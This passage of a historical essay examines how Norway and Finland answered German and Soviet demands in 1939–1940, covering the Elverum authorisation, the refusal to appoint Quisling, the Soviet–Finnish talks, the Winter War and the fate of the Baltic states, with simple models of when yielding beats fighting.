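The heavy cruiser *Blücher* led the German ships towards Oslo. According to the Royal Court of Norway's *World War II*, the troops on board were to arrest the king and the ministers to force Norway to capitulate at once. The fortress of Oscarsborg stood at the narrowest point of the fjord. Its commander, Colonel Birger Eriksen, had too few men because the cabinet had never fully mobilised the coastal forts, and he had no orders that clearly covered the situation. According to WW2Today's *Denmark and Norway invaded*, he said he would be either decorated or court-martialled. He opened fire with two old guns and then with torpedoes, and the ship sank with much of its crew.

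The Germans might have avoided this. Vidkun Quisling, a former defence minister who led the small Norwegian Nazi party, Nasjonal Samling, had met Hitler in Berlin in December 1939. A German note from May 1940, cited in *9 April revised* (Borgersrud, 2014), indicates that Quisling had strongly advised against sailing past Oscarsborg and recommended landing at towns further down the fjord.

The sinking of the *Blücher* allowed the cabinet's refusal to stand but did not cause it, since the ministers were already giving their answer while the ship was burning. If the ship had docked soon after daybreak as planned, German soldiers could have reached the ministers before they left. As prisoners, the ministers could still have refused to sign, but they could not have directed a war, and few army units would have known whom to obey.

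The delay lasted only hours, because German troops also landed by air outside the city. Det norske Arbeiderparti's *Beretning 9. april-25. september 1940* (1945), the Labour Party's report on its own conduct in 1940, says the party's office heard at about ten in the morning that the Germans would be in the city centre within the hour. By then the special train had been gone for more than two and a half hours. Carl Joachim Hambro, the president of the Storting, had ordered it during the night to take parliament to Hamar, 125 kilometres to the north, and the king and cabinet were also on board. In Copenhagen, General Prior had asked his king to leave the city for a nearby army camp. Hambro had a train and a destination, and those leaving Oslo did not have to decide whether leaving meant fighting to the last.

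### Parliament agrees to talk

At Hamar, Prime Minister Johan Nygaardsvold's Labour cabinet began to doubt whether it should stay in office and offered to resign, but King Haakon VII thought the moment too uncertain for a change of government. Three men from the other parties joined the cabinet instead.

When parliament resumed at 6.30 p.m., 142 members discussed the German demands and decided to negotiate, according to *April 1940*, a chronology on the private site WWII Norge. They broke off at 7.40 on news that German troops had reached Jessheim, on the road north. A second train took them 30 kilometres further, to Elverum, where they met in the school gymnasium and chose Mowinckel, Lykke and Sundby as negotiators. Elverum Folk High School also mentions a delegation that stood ready the next day, so the private site is not the only source for the choice.

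Ten minutes before the members of parliament broke off their meeting at Hamar, Quisling went on the radio, claimed that the cabinet had resigned and named himself prime minister. According to Elverum Folk High School, his coup probably strengthened the members' will to oppose any approach to the Germans. It may have, but if the chronology is right, parliament still appointed negotiators about two hours after he spoke, so his broadcast did not end the interest in a settlement.

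Norway had also agreed only to talk, not to surrender. In Papers Past's *Norway Declares Will Join Allies*, a news report of 11 April, Hambro says that Norway had offered to negotiate if the Germans stopped hostilities. Bräuer, the German minister, answered that Germany's action "developed automatically", much as he had told Koht at dawn. Parliament wanted a ceasefire before discussing terms, but Bräuer had no power to grant one.

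### The Elverum authorisation

The members could not go on moving from town to town. Before they dispersed, Hambro proposed giving the cabinet general powers, and he worded the proposal on the spot. Until the cabinet and the Storting's Presidium (its presiding officers) could call parliament together again, the cabinet was "to safeguard the interests of the realm" and take whatever decisions the country's security and future required. Elverum Folk High School says the members adopted the proposal unanimously. According to the Storting, they held no formal vote, which probably means nobody objected.

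The authority that parliament gave the cabinet had a weak legal basis. Svensk Tidskrift says that it had no support in the constitution, that no committee examined it, and that parliament did not divide into its two chambers to consider it. It was justified by necessity, on the view that a nation may do what it must to survive. Norway's Supreme Court later upheld what the cabinet had done under it. The Storting's *Democracy back in action* notes that the term of the parliament that gave the authority ran out in 1941, before the war ended.

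Under the authorisation, the government's authority no longer depended on where it sat. Germany took the parliament building but gained none of parliament's powers, because the ministers had taken those with them. The authorisation also made the ministers harder to replace, since anyone in Oslo who wanted to sign for Norway would first have to explain why the cabinet's authority had lapsed.

Hambro's text established who could decide for Norway but did not rule out a settlement, though people often treat it as a decision to fight. A cabinet that thought the country's interests required a ceasefire could have ordered one with the same authority, and parliament had just named three men to explore a settlement.

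### The roadblock and the king's answer

While parliament was sitting, a German detachment was driving towards Elverum in buses and cars to capture the king and the politicians. About 90 Norwegians, some of them civilians from shooting clubs, had blocked the road at the farm of Midtskogen with parked vehicles. They opened fire when the Germans arrived in the early hours. The fight lasted between one and two hours. The Germans turned back after one of their leaders, Spiller, was wounded; he died that morning. One young Norwegian rifleman went to hospital. Without this small action, the Germans might well have reached Elverum that night and found Koht, who had stayed behind when the king and the other ministers moved on to Nybergsund.

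On the evening of 9 April a telegram reached Elverum asking the king to receive Bräuer. The two men met at the school the following afternoon, first alone, at Bräuer's insistence, and then with Koht. According to the White Paper, Bräuer said that the demands of the previous morning no longer satisfied Germany, which now required a new government it could have confidence in, with Quisling as prime minister and ministers chosen by him.

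The king and Koht answered that the Norwegian people did not have confidence in Quisling. Koht then said the cabinet was willing to resign and asked whether Germany would consider a friendly government made up of other people. Bräuer could make concessions about the other ministers, but Hitler insisted on Quisling.

Haakon told Bräuer that as a constitutional monarch he could not answer without his ministers. He put the demand to them at Nybergsund that evening and said he dreaded the responsibility for what would happen to the country if they refused. "The Government must make the decision, but my position is clear", he said, in the Royal Court's translation. He could not appoint Quisling, and if the cabinet wanted to accept, he would abdicate. *Kongeparken in Nybergsund*, a page on Trysil's tourist site, quotes him as saying that he did not want his own view to influence the ministers.

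Haakon's offer to abdicate almost certainly influenced his ministers, but he was probably not overruling a cabinet that wanted to give in, because Koht had objected to Quisling hours earlier. The cabinet could order the army to stop firing without the king, but it could not lawfully make Quisling prime minister, as Hitler wanted, because the constitution gave that appointment to the king.

Koht telephoned the answer to Bräuer, who was at Eidsvoll station on his way back to Oslo. In the White Paper, Bräuer asks whether Norwegian resistance will continue and Koht replies, "Yes, as long as possible." In the local version, Bräuer says there will be war, and Koht replies that it has already started. The next morning the government published a proclamation calling on the whole people to continue the struggle, and the king declared his full support, as the Northern Advocate's *Norway Determined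 To Resist* (1940) reported.

Quisling had sent his own envoy, Captain Irgens, to Nybergsund to win over the king. According to a Norwegian speech printed in Virksomme ord's *Riksrådsforhandlingene I*, Irgens told a minister on the morning of 11 April that Haakon had given the only answer worthy of a king of Norway. That evening, German bombs fell around the house where the king had slept.

### Whether Norway would have settled

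Norway might have ended up like Denmark if Hitler had been content with the terms of 9 April. The best evidence is Koht's question about a friendly government, which the cabinet itself published in a document meant to rally Norwegians and foreign opinion to its side. A government that wanted to look heroic would hardly have invented an offer to resign in favour of people Germany liked. The cabinet did have some reason to stress how accommodating it had been, and the British radio summary praised it for going to "the utmost limit of conciliation". That gave it a motive to colour its account of the conversation, but not to invent the main point.

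Koht was not acting alone either. Parliament had decided to negotiate the evening before and had named three men to do it.

The refusal at dawn points the other way, because the cabinet then rejected the milder terms, which did not mention Quisling. By the evening, only the loss of Oslo and the main ports had made those terms more attractive. Germany was also most unlikely to meet Hambro's condition of a ceasefire, since its army needed the whole country and was winning it quickly. And while Bräuer was arranging to talk to the king, German soldiers were on the road to seize the king, which must have made German promises harder to trust.

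In the earlier worked example, with a 0.3 chance that Allied help would save the country and a 0.8 chance that Germany would keep its word, fighting is worth 17 and accepting the terms of 9 April is worth 42. To prefer fighting at dawn, the ministers must have thought Germany less than about 18 per cent likely to keep its promise, or valued having fought at more than 35 points rather than the example's 10. The Quisling demand lowered s, the share of independence that Norway would keep. Once s falls below about 0.19, fighting is better even for a government that thinks Germany 80 per cent likely to keep its word. The demand therefore gave the waverers a reason to join those who had wanted to refuse all along.

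Historians disagree about whether Hitler planned this demand in advance. Magne Skodvin, whose 1956 thesis shaped most later Norwegian work, held that Hitler had no plan for Quisling and expected a "Danish solution", in which the shock of invasion would make the government cooperate. In Skodvin's view, a few Nazi officials in Oslo set up the coup on their own initiative, and Hitler accepted it afterwards.

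Borgersrud argues that Quisling was probably Hitler's alternative if the government refused. A German planning note of January 1940 already provided for willing Norwegians to replace a government that resisted. General Nikolaus von Falkenhorst, who commanded the invasion, told interrogators in 1945 that Bräuer had spoken of a special order from Hitler, received on the evening of 8 April. By his account, the order was to have the king recognise a Quisling government once the ministers were under arrest. On 11 April Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that "our helper Quisling" was taking over.

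None of this evidence is conclusive, because the January note does not name Quisling, Falkenhorst was repeating a conversation from five years before, and Goebbels was writing after the coup. If Borgersrud is right, the cabinet's refusal at dawn caused the harsher demand, and the milder terms were no longer on offer by the time parliament was ready to discuss them. If Skodvin is right, a chance event prevented a settlement that the two sides might otherwise have reached.

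The Germans dismissed Quisling on 14 April and accepted the Supreme Court's council for civil affairs in the occupied districts. His government had never met, and five of the eight men he had named as ministers had not taken office, according to the Norwegian Government's *Illegal Vidkun Quisling government in Oslo 1940*. A London report of that month, kept by Papers Past, says that the Germans were willing to sacrifice him for a government that would accept their terms. This concession might have worked on 10 April, but it came after German aircraft had spent days hunting the king and cabinet and the Allies had promised troops, and the Norwegian government went on fighting.

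*The Consequences Of Quisling*, a 1941 newspaper article (Papers Past), called Quisling "the traitor who saved those he tried to betray". That probably gives him too much credit. Without the demand for Quisling, the talks would probably have continued past 10 April, but they are much less likely to have produced an agreement. The Norwegians would not talk seriously until the Germans stopped advancing, which the Germans would not do during talks.

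### Sixty-two days

Britain was closer to helping Norway than it had ever been to helping Denmark. According to the British official history on ibiblio, troops bound for Trondheim, Stavanger and Bergen were aboard ships in Scottish waters by 7 April, two days before the invasion. But the Germans reached all three ports first, and Allied help could not save the south. News that resistance there had ended reached people in the Labour Party on the evening of 1 May. By then the king and cabinet were on their way to Tromsø in a British cruiser. The Norwegian Government's *Norway's Council of State during Second World War* records that they held a formal Council of State on board while at sea.

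Allied help made a difference in the north. Norwegian, British, French and Polish troops retook the ore port of Narvik on 28 May. For more than a month the king reigned over part of his country from a log cabin in the forest, chosen so that the Germans would not bomb Tromsø because he was there. But the Allies were losing the battle in France and decided to withdraw their troops, and Norway could not hold the north alone. The king and the ministers left Tromsø on 7 June in the cruiser *Devonshire*, and the forces they left behind capitulated on 10 June.

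Pryser (1994), in *Arbeiderbevegelsen i motstandskampen* ("The labour movement in the resistance struggle"), describes the cabinet's choices to capitulate in northern Norway and to continue the war from London as two parts of one decision. The surrender of 10 June ended the army's fighting in Norway but did not make peace between the two states or transfer authority to Germany. The cabinet kept its powers under the authorisation, and with them control of Norway's large merchant fleet, most of which was beyond German reach. Germany also treated the war as unfinished. Hitler's decree of 24 April put a German commissioner, Josef Terboven, in charge of the country. Borgersrud reads the decree as in effect a declaration of war, and says that Hitler refused to end the state of war despite Quisling's later efforts.

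Terboven still wanted a Norwegian signature. Since Hambro had left the country, Terboven turned in June to the members of the Presidium who had stayed. On 17 June, the day France asked for an armistice, they declared the Elverum authorisation invalid. They agreed to a "Council of the Realm" that would take over from king and cabinet, and asked Haakon to abdicate. They also offered to make peace if Hitler thought the time had come. According to the Southland Times' *German Council in Oslo* (1940), Koht replied on the radio that no constitutional body had the right to replace parliament. On 8 July the king refused to abdicate.

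In September members of parliament voted on the plan in their party groups. They rejected the permanent removal of the royal house by 80 votes to 50, but accepted its removal until the end of the war by 75 to 55. The talks collapsed only because the Presidium would not accept more than three members of Quisling's party on the council. On 25 September Terboven appointed thirteen ministers of his own, nine of them from that party.

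The summer of 1940 provides the strongest evidence against the heroic account. The historian Øystein Sørensen says in an interview in the University of Oslo's *Norway 1940* that the Presidium and many other Norwegians were willing to sacrifice both king and government for an agreement. He tries to judge them as people who did not know how the war would end. Tor Bomann-Larsen, the king's biographer, argues in The Local's *King saved Norway from joining Nazis* (2013) that Norwegians have largely forgotten how ready their elite was to cooperate. Both are discussing mainly that summer, after France had fallen and the Allied troops had left. Politicians who gave up hope in June might have behaved differently in April, when British help was on its way.

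The commission of inquiry judged the Presidium's plan unconstitutional, but the authorisation had no basis in the constitution either. Svensk Tidskrift distinguishes the two by arguing that necessity excuses only what a country cannot avoid doing. A parliament that could not meet had to leave its powers with someone, but a few of its officers did not have to remove the king under pressure from a foreign commissioner. The two also differed in practice. The men in Oslo could sign whatever Terboven put in front of them, but the Norwegian ships and soldiers abroad took their orders from London.

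## What was demanded and whether promises were trusted: Finland and the Baltic states, 1939–1940

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some islands, a strip of border land and a naval base, and offered a larger area of land in return. These demands were much smaller than Germany's demands on Czechoslovakia or Norway. Under the earlier comparison, a state should refuse such a limited demand only if it thinks the stronger state is very unlikely to stop there. A state may also refuse because it doubts that refusal will lead to war. Both beliefs were common in Helsinki that autumn. In the same weeks, the Soviet Union demanded bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and all three accepted.

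### The Soviet demands

Finland and Soviet Russia fixed their border in the Treaty of Tartu in 1920. They signed a non-aggression treaty in 1932 and later extended it to the end of 1945. On 17 September 1939, as the Red Army marched into Poland, the Soviet premier and foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, assured the Finnish envoy in Moscow that the Soviet Union would stay neutral towards Finland. He enclosed a copy of his note to Poland, in which he argued that the Polish state had ceased to exist and that Soviet agreements with it had therefore lapsed.

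*The Development of Finnish–Soviet Relations During the Autumn of 1939* (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, 1940) contains both notes. The Finnish government chose which documents to include, but Molotov described most of the Soviet demands in a public speech, and his account largely agrees with the Finnish one.

On 5 October Molotov invited Finland to send a minister or delegate to discuss "concrete political questions", but would not say what they were. Three days later the Soviet envoy in Helsinki, Derevianski, complained that Finland had been slower to respond than the Baltic states and asked whether its delegate would have extensive powers. Foreign Minister Eljas Erkko replied that any decision would need the approval of the government or parliament. Stalin therefore could not get a binding signature from the delegate in one night, the way Hitler had from Hácha.

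The delegate was J. K. Paasikivi, a former prime minister who had led the Finnish side at Tartu. On 12 October the Soviet leaders proposed a mutual assistance pact like those they were signing with the Baltic states. They dropped the idea when the Finns said it was incompatible with neutrality. On 14 October Stalin and Molotov gave Paasikivi a written list of demands:

- **Hanko:** a 30-year lease of this port at the mouth of the Gulf of Finland, with up to 5,000 Soviet troops, and the use of nearby Lappohja bay as an anchorage.
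- **The Karelian Isthmus:** a new border from Koivisto to Lipola on this neck of land between the Gulf and Lake Ladoga. The existing border was 32 kilometres from Leningrad.
- **The islands:** Suursaari, Seiskari, Lavansaari, Tytärsaari and Koivisto.
- **The Arctic coast:** the western part of the Fishermen's Peninsula.
- **Fortifications:** the removal of the fortified zones on both sides of the border.
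- **Alliances:** a promise by each state not to join any group hostile to the other.

Finland would have ceded 2,761 square kilometres, not counting Hanko. In exchange, the Soviet Union offered 5,529 square kilometres around Repola and Porajärvi in Soviet Karelia, so Finland's total area would have grown. Moscow would also stop objecting to Finnish fortifications on the Åland Islands, provided that no other country took part. But tens of thousands of people lived on the land to be ceded, and the new border would have run close to Viipuri, Finland's largest export harbour. The Finnish government thought the land on offer had little military or economic value.

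The Soviet Union said it needed these changes to protect Leningrad, which had about as many inhabitants as all of Finland. Guns at Hanko and Paldiski, in Estonia, could together keep an enemy fleet out of the Gulf of Finland. The Finns accepted that Leningrad's safety was a real concern. But Hanko was about 130 kilometres west of Helsinki, and Finnish ministers pointed out that troops there could also attack Finland.

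### Four weeks of talks

Paasikivi went home for instructions and returned on 23 October with Väinö Tanner, the finance minister and leader of the Social Democrats. They offered several islands and a small border change. Molotov and Stalin answered the same day that the Soviet terms were already a minimum, but reduced them slightly. The Soviet Union would keep only 4,000 men at Hanko, and only until the war between Germany and the Western powers ended, and would take a little less of the Isthmus.

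The delegates returned to Helsinki again, where the cabinet consulted the party leaders, who agreed unanimously on the reply. On 31 October it approved a larger offer. That day Molotov made the Soviet demands public. He called them modest and warned that looking for excuses to prevent an agreement would do Finland "great harm". The Finns had kept the details secret because they feared that publicity would make the dispute a matter of Soviet prestige.

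| Issue | Finnish offer, 23 October | Last Finnish offer, November | Last Soviet position, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanko | None | None | Lease, purchase or exchange, or nearby islands instead |
| Isthmus border | Give up the Kuokkala salient, moving the border 13 km at that point | A larger area, up to the Vammeljoki river and Lake Kaukjärvi | Slightly less than before, but still including Koivisto |
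| Gulf islands | Seiskari, Peninsaari, Lavansaari and Tytärsaari; talks on Suursaari | The same, plus the southern part of Suursaari | All of Suursaari |
| Fishermen's Peninsula | None | The western part north of Pummanki fjord | Willing to consider the Finnish offer |
| Fortifications on the Isthmus | Keep them | Keep them | Demand withdrawn |

The Finns objected to a foreign base on Finnish soil, so Molotov argued that the base would be on Soviet soil if Finland sold the land at Hanko. The Soviet side also suggested that Finland could sell a few nearby islands instead. On 9 November the Finns refused to cede any base on their coast in any form, and Molotov sent their memorandum back. The delegates left Moscow on 13 November, saying they hoped that later talks would succeed.

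By then the main disagreements were over Hanko and how far the border on the Isthmus should move. The Soviet concessions and the time Stalin gave to the talks suggest that he wanted an agreement. He took part in six of the seven meetings, which his biographer Stephen Kotkin considers unprecedented, according to jkpaasikivi.fi's *Paasikivi in Moscow*.

### Whether Finland chose war

Paasikivi and Field Marshal Gustaf Mannerheim, who would command the army in the war, favoured larger concessions. Mannerheim said that the government did not have the army its foreign policy required. Finland had always assumed that Russia would be busy elsewhere if war came, but in late 1939 it was not. Mannerheim almost resigned in November over his quarrel with Erkko and Prime Minister A. K. Cajander. Erkko did not expect Moscow to attack, and Paasikivi later called the conflict "Erkko's war".

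Erkko also feared that one concession would lead to the next. In a speech on 1 November he asked what would guarantee new treaties if the Soviet Union did not observe the existing ones. This was a fair question, but it applied equally to the treaty Finland was offering to sign. Distrust of Stalin better explains why the Finns would give up outlying islands but not Hanko. If Stalin broke his word after receiving the islands, Finland could still defend itself much as before, whereas a base at Hanko would already have put his troops behind the Finnish defences.

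The earlier comparison assumed that refusing meant fighting, but the Finns also had to consider the chance that the Soviet Union would not attack. If t is the probability of an attack after a refusal and F is the value of fighting, refusing is worth 100(1 − t) + tF. If the demand leaves the weaker state with nine-tenths of what it values, and the other illustrative values stay the same, yielding is worth 10 + 80q, where q is again the chance that the stronger state keeps its promise.

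| Chance of a kept promise (q) | Value of yielding | Refuse if t is below: 0.3 chance of preserving independence by fighting | Refuse if t is below: 0.05 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74 | 31% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 89% | 70% |

Two ministers could trust Stalin equally and still disagree about whether to yield. If both thought he was 50 per cent likely to keep his word, one who put the risk of war after a refusal at 30 per cent should have refused, and one who put it at 70 per cent should have yielded. A minister who trusted Stalin less should have accepted a higher risk of war.

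The invasion surprised the Finnish government, according to talvisota.fi's *Politics of the Winter War*, even though Finland had prepared for it. Finland began calling up troops on 9 October, before it knew the Soviet demands, and started to assemble the rest of its field army on 14 October. Museo Militaria's *Winter war* explains that the government called this mobilisation "extra refresher exercises" to make it look less alarming. Six months later, the Danish cabinet had the same fear of provoking a stronger neighbour and chose not to mobilise.

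On 26 November Molotov claimed that Finnish artillery had fired on Soviet troops at the border village of Mainila, killing four men and wounding nine. He demanded that Finland pull its forces back 20 to 25 kilometres. Finland denied firing and proposed a joint inquiry and a withdrawal by both sides. The Soviet Union cancelled the non-aggression treaty on the 28th, broke off relations on the 29th and invaded on the 30th. Museo Militaria says the Soviet Union staged the shelling as a pretext.

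Finland's last note still offered to discuss moving its troops away from Leningrad, which a government that had chosen war would hardly have done. The ministers had taken a risk because they thought war was unlikely, and had called up the army in case they were wrong. The published documents do not settle whether they would have given up Hanko if they had been certain of war.

Stalin seems to have misjudged the Finns too. Museo Militaria says their refusal surprised him. Leon Trotsky, his exiled rival, thought Stalin had expected the threat of invasion to be enough. Trotsky was not an impartial judge of Stalin, but the invasion was poorly prepared, which fits his explanation.

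### Why power makes promises less believable

A very strong state can easily carry out a threat, which makes the threat believable. But the same strength lets it easily make another demand after the weaker state complies, so its promise to stop is harder to believe. This is the central argument of *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, which concludes that greater power can help or hurt coercion, depending on which effect is larger.

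In their view, a strong state can make up for this by earning a reputation for restraint, that is, for leaving other states alone once they have complied. This reputation suggests that the state's aims are limited. It also gives the state something to lose by cheating, because it may want other governments to trust its promises later.

In the reputation model, a weak state fights to discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, that a weak state may refuse because it expects those demands whatever it does and so has nothing to gain by yielding. Erkko's question about treaties fits their explanation better, since he was doubting the Soviet Union's word rather than trying to make Finland look tough.

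An online survey of 1,028 Americans, designed to be nationally representative, tested the argument in March 2018. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. China promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused. Experts in the story took "active measures" to mean provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

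The researchers randomly varied two details. Participants read that either China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region. Some also read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands, while others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then estimated how likely China was to act against American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely if it agreed. Finally, they advised the American government on a four-point scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

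| Change in the story | Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | Belief in the promise (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China had the stronger forces | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China had kept its agreement with Vietnam | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

As predicted, greater power made China's threat more believable and its promise less believable. The effect on the threat was larger, so participants became less willing to resist a stronger China. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and made participants about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

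The experiment supports the reasoning but gives little evidence of how much it mattered in 1939. The effects were small, and China's military superiority explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in how far participants believed the threat. The participants were also citizens of a superpower giving advice about distant islands, and none of them had to consider losing their own country. The survey did not find that extra power made coercion less successful overall, though Cebul and colleagues suggest that it could when a threat is already so believable that more power adds little to it.

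The Soviet Union had no reputation for restraint in October 1939. It had just invaded Poland despite its agreements with that country. Its pacts with the Baltic states were only days or weeks old, too recent to show whether it would leave compliant states alone. It was also a neighbour that could easily send its army across the border. Later research by Sechser, cited by Cebul and colleagues, found that both characteristics make weak states more likely to resist.

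### The Baltic states accept

Estonia signed a mutual assistance pact with the Soviet Union at the end of September 1939, and Latvia and Lithuania followed in October. All three agreed to Soviet bases on their territory, and the Soviet Union promised to respect their independence. In its memorandum to Finland of 14 October, the Soviet Union gave its duty to defend Estonia's independence as a reason for wanting Hanko. Derevianski had told Erkko that the Baltic example showed how successful such talks could be. Erkko replied that it was impossible to imagine Finland accepting a similar arrangement.

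In June 1940 the Red Army occupied all three Baltic states, and the Soviet Union then annexed them. On 30 June Molotov told Lithuania's foreign minister that small nations were fated to disappear. According to jkpaasikivi.fi, he said that the Baltic nations and Finland would become part of the "glorious family of Soviet nations".

If the Baltic governments thought a war would be nearly hopeless, they could prefer yielding even without trusting Stalin. But accepting the bases put Soviet troops inside their borders, which reduced whatever chance they had of resisting later. The Munich Agreement had weakened Czechoslovakia in the same way by taking its fortifications.

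The Baltic occupations are strong evidence that Stalin's promises were worth little, but they do not prove that Finland would have met the same fate if it had accepted the Soviet terms. Finland would have had one Soviet base and no mutual assistance pact. Stalin also moved against the Baltic states in June 1940, as France's collapse was changing the balance of power in Europe. He might have behaved differently towards a larger country with an intact army. Still, the Finnish government would have taken a large risk by trusting him to stop at Hanko.

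In the spring of 1940, after the war, Paasikivi and Väinö Voionmaa, a Social Democratic member of parliament, were in Moscow to settle the details of a harsh peace. They wondered whether Estonia had chosen the better path, but Estonia lost its independence a few months later.

### The Winter War

Soviet aircraft bombed Helsinki on the first day of the invasion. Parliament gave the government a unanimous vote of confidence, but a new cabinet took over the next day to try to restart talks. Risto Ryti, the governor of the central bank, became prime minister, and Tanner replaced Erkko as foreign minister.

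The Soviet Union refused to negotiate with Ryti's government. It had set up a "People's Government" under the Finnish Communist Otto Kuusinen in Terijoki, a town near the border, and signed a treaty with it on 2 December. When the League of Nations invited the Soviet Union to discuss the war, Molotov replied that his country was not at war with Finland, because Kuusinen's government had asked for its help. Moscow rejected American mediation and an approach through Sweden on the same grounds. The Soviet Union was now in effect demanding the whole country, and it offered Ryti's government nothing in return for yielding.

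By the end of December the Finnish army had stopped the Soviet advance on the Isthmus. The Red Army then tripled its forces there. On 10 January the left-wing writer Hella Wuolijoki, with Tanner's permission, began informal talks in Stockholm with the Soviet envoy Alexandra Kollontai. On 29 January Moscow told Sweden that it was willing to make an agreement with Ryti's government.

On 5 February Tanner met Kollontai, and the same day Britain and France decided to send troops to Finland. For the next month the Finnish cabinet tried to keep both peace talks and Allied help possible. The Soviet terms arrived about a week after the meeting and were much harsher than those of the previous autumn. Moscow now wanted Hanko, the whole Karelian Isthmus and land north of Lake Ladoga. At almost the same time a new Soviet offensive broke through the Mannerheim Line, the main Finnish defences on the Isthmus.

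The Allied troops could reach Finland only through Norway and Sweden, and both countries refused to let them pass. talvisota.fi's *Peace negotiations* reports that the Swedish prime minister, Per Albin Hansson, told Tanner that Sweden would have to join the war on the Soviet side if the Allies tried to force their way through. Britain and France wanted Finland to formally appeal for help, partly to put pressure on Sweden and Norway. They also wanted Finland to keep fighting because they thought a Finnish–Soviet peace would be a victory for Germany.

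The Soviet Union wanted an answer by 1 March. The Finnish cabinet decided to accept the terms on 29 February, but changed its mind the next day, partly under Allied pressure, and let the deadline pass. On 5 March it chose peace, but left open the option of calling for Allied help.

Ryti, Paasikivi and Voionmaa went to Moscow with General Rudolf Walden. On 8 March Molotov presented even harsher terms, including parts of Salla and Kuusamo further north, a larger area at Hanko and the construction of a railway towards the Soviet border. Lähteenmäki (2014), in *Bad blood and humiliation*, uses Voionmaa's diary to follow the talks. Paasikivi reminded the Soviet delegation that Stalin had asked for far less before the war and had considered that enough to protect Leningrad. Stalin did not attend, and Molotov made no concessions.

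On 9 March a Finnish colonel telegraphed news of extensive British plans that might strengthen the delegates' position. Neither the delegates nor Tanner believed the plans would come to anything. Two days later Mannerheim told the government that Viipuri would fall within days. He could not guarantee that the army would hold for a month, and the promised help might take five weeks even if Sweden and Norway let it through.

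The delegates signed the peace treaty on the night of 12–13 March, and the fighting stopped at 11 a.m. on the 13th. Two ministers had opposed the treaty. Parliament approved it on the 15th by 145 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions and 42 absent.

About 26,000 Finns had died. History Today's *'How Finland Survived Stalin' by Kimmo Rentola review* puts Soviet deaths at more than 120,000. Finland lost about 35,000 square kilometres, roughly a tenth of its territory, including Viipuri. That was more than twelve times what the Soviet Union had asked for in October, and this time Finland received no land in exchange. It also had to lease Hanko, which it had earlier refused to do.

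Finland would have done much better to accept the terms offered in October, if that agreement had lasted. The peace of March 1940 depended less on Stalin's word, because Finland still had an army and Stalin now knew how hard it was to fight. In his radio speech that day, Tanner explained that it was better to make peace "so long as our resistance remains unbroken".

### Why Moscow settled

No first-hand archival source explains why Stalin abandoned Kuusinen's government and dealt with Ryti's. According to talvisota.fi, he most likely wanted to avoid a war with Britain and France, which Soviet intelligence knew in January were preparing to help Finland. Moscow also agreed to talk two days before it began the attacks leading up to its main offensive. It may have wanted another way out of the war in case the offensive failed to bring a quick victory.

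Other accounts give individuals more credit. The German envoy in Helsinki, Wipert von Blücher, later said that Kollontai had persuaded Stalin to make peace. In June 1940 the Finnish envoy in Berlin passed on a German informant's claim that Germany had talked Stalin out of demanding control of south-western Finland. That claim is hard to reconcile with Hitler's order forbidding German officials to mediate, and by then Germans had some reason to want Finnish gratitude.

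Heavy losses and slow progress can explain why Stalin opened talks in January, but fear of Allied intervention better explains why he stopped fighting in March, when his army was winning. Mannerheim thought help might arrive in about five weeks, and conquering the rest of Finland could well have taken longer. The Allied expedition never set out, but the threat of it probably helped Finland more than the few troops who could have reached the front would have. The threat mattered only because the Finnish army had held out long enough for the Allies to start preparing.

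Stalin did not rule out a return to his earlier aim, and he kept Kuusinen's government in existence until April. Later in 1940 the Soviet Union demanded land access to Hanko and the demilitarisation of the Åland Islands, and Finland accepted both demands. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union majority control of the Petsamo nickel mine, and in the spring of 1941 Germany supported that refusal.

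In November 1940 Molotov told Hitler in Berlin that Germany and the Soviet Union had carried out their agreement on spheres of influence everywhere except in Finland, and that the Soviet Union meant to settle the matter. Hitler wanted no new war there. Paasikivi, who had once argued for larger concessions, did not learn of the conversation until June 1941. He said that if the report was true, it showed that "the masters of the Soviet Union cannot be trusted whatsoever".

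## Which differences explain who capitulated

Czechoslovakia and Denmark capitulated, Norway and Finland fought, and Luxembourg's government left without doing either. Denmark and Norway are the best pair to compare first because they had so much in common on the morning of 9 April 1940 but made opposite choices.

### Denmark and Norway

According to Ziemke's *The German Decision To Invade Norway and Denmark*, an American army history, the first objective of the German operation was to make both governments surrender without a fight. Under the plan, a staff officer in civilian clothes would go to each capital two days before the landings. He would brief the German envoy, who knew nothing until then, the evening before the landings, and once the troops had landed he would signal the government's answer to them in code. Borgersrud reports that in Oslo a Lieutenant-Colonel Pohlman told the envoy,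 Bräuer, on the evening of 8 April how to "convince" the Norwegians. Time's *Northern Theatre* describes the notes that the two envoys delivered as "virtually identical".

Denmark and Norway were both neutral democracies with prime ministers from the labour movement, and their kings were brothers. Both countries had discounted warnings from the same Dutch attaché. Denmark had 14,000 or 15,000 men under arms and Norway, by Ziemke's count, had 16,000. Both cabinets answered the German ultimatum in less than two hours.

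The wording of the note, the promise in it, the surprise and the size of the standing army can't by themselves explain why Denmark accepted and Norway refused. The lack of time can't either, since Norway's cabinet refused in about an hour, less time than the Danes took to accept.

One of several remaining differences is where the German soldiers were. In Copenhagen, they were fighting the Royal Guard outside the palace while the king and his ministers talked. In Oslo, German troops were due to arrive at 4.15 a.m., according to the chronology on WWII Norge, shortly before Bräuer presented his note. If the *Blücher* had arrived on schedule, the Norwegian ministers would have been in much the same position as the Danes.

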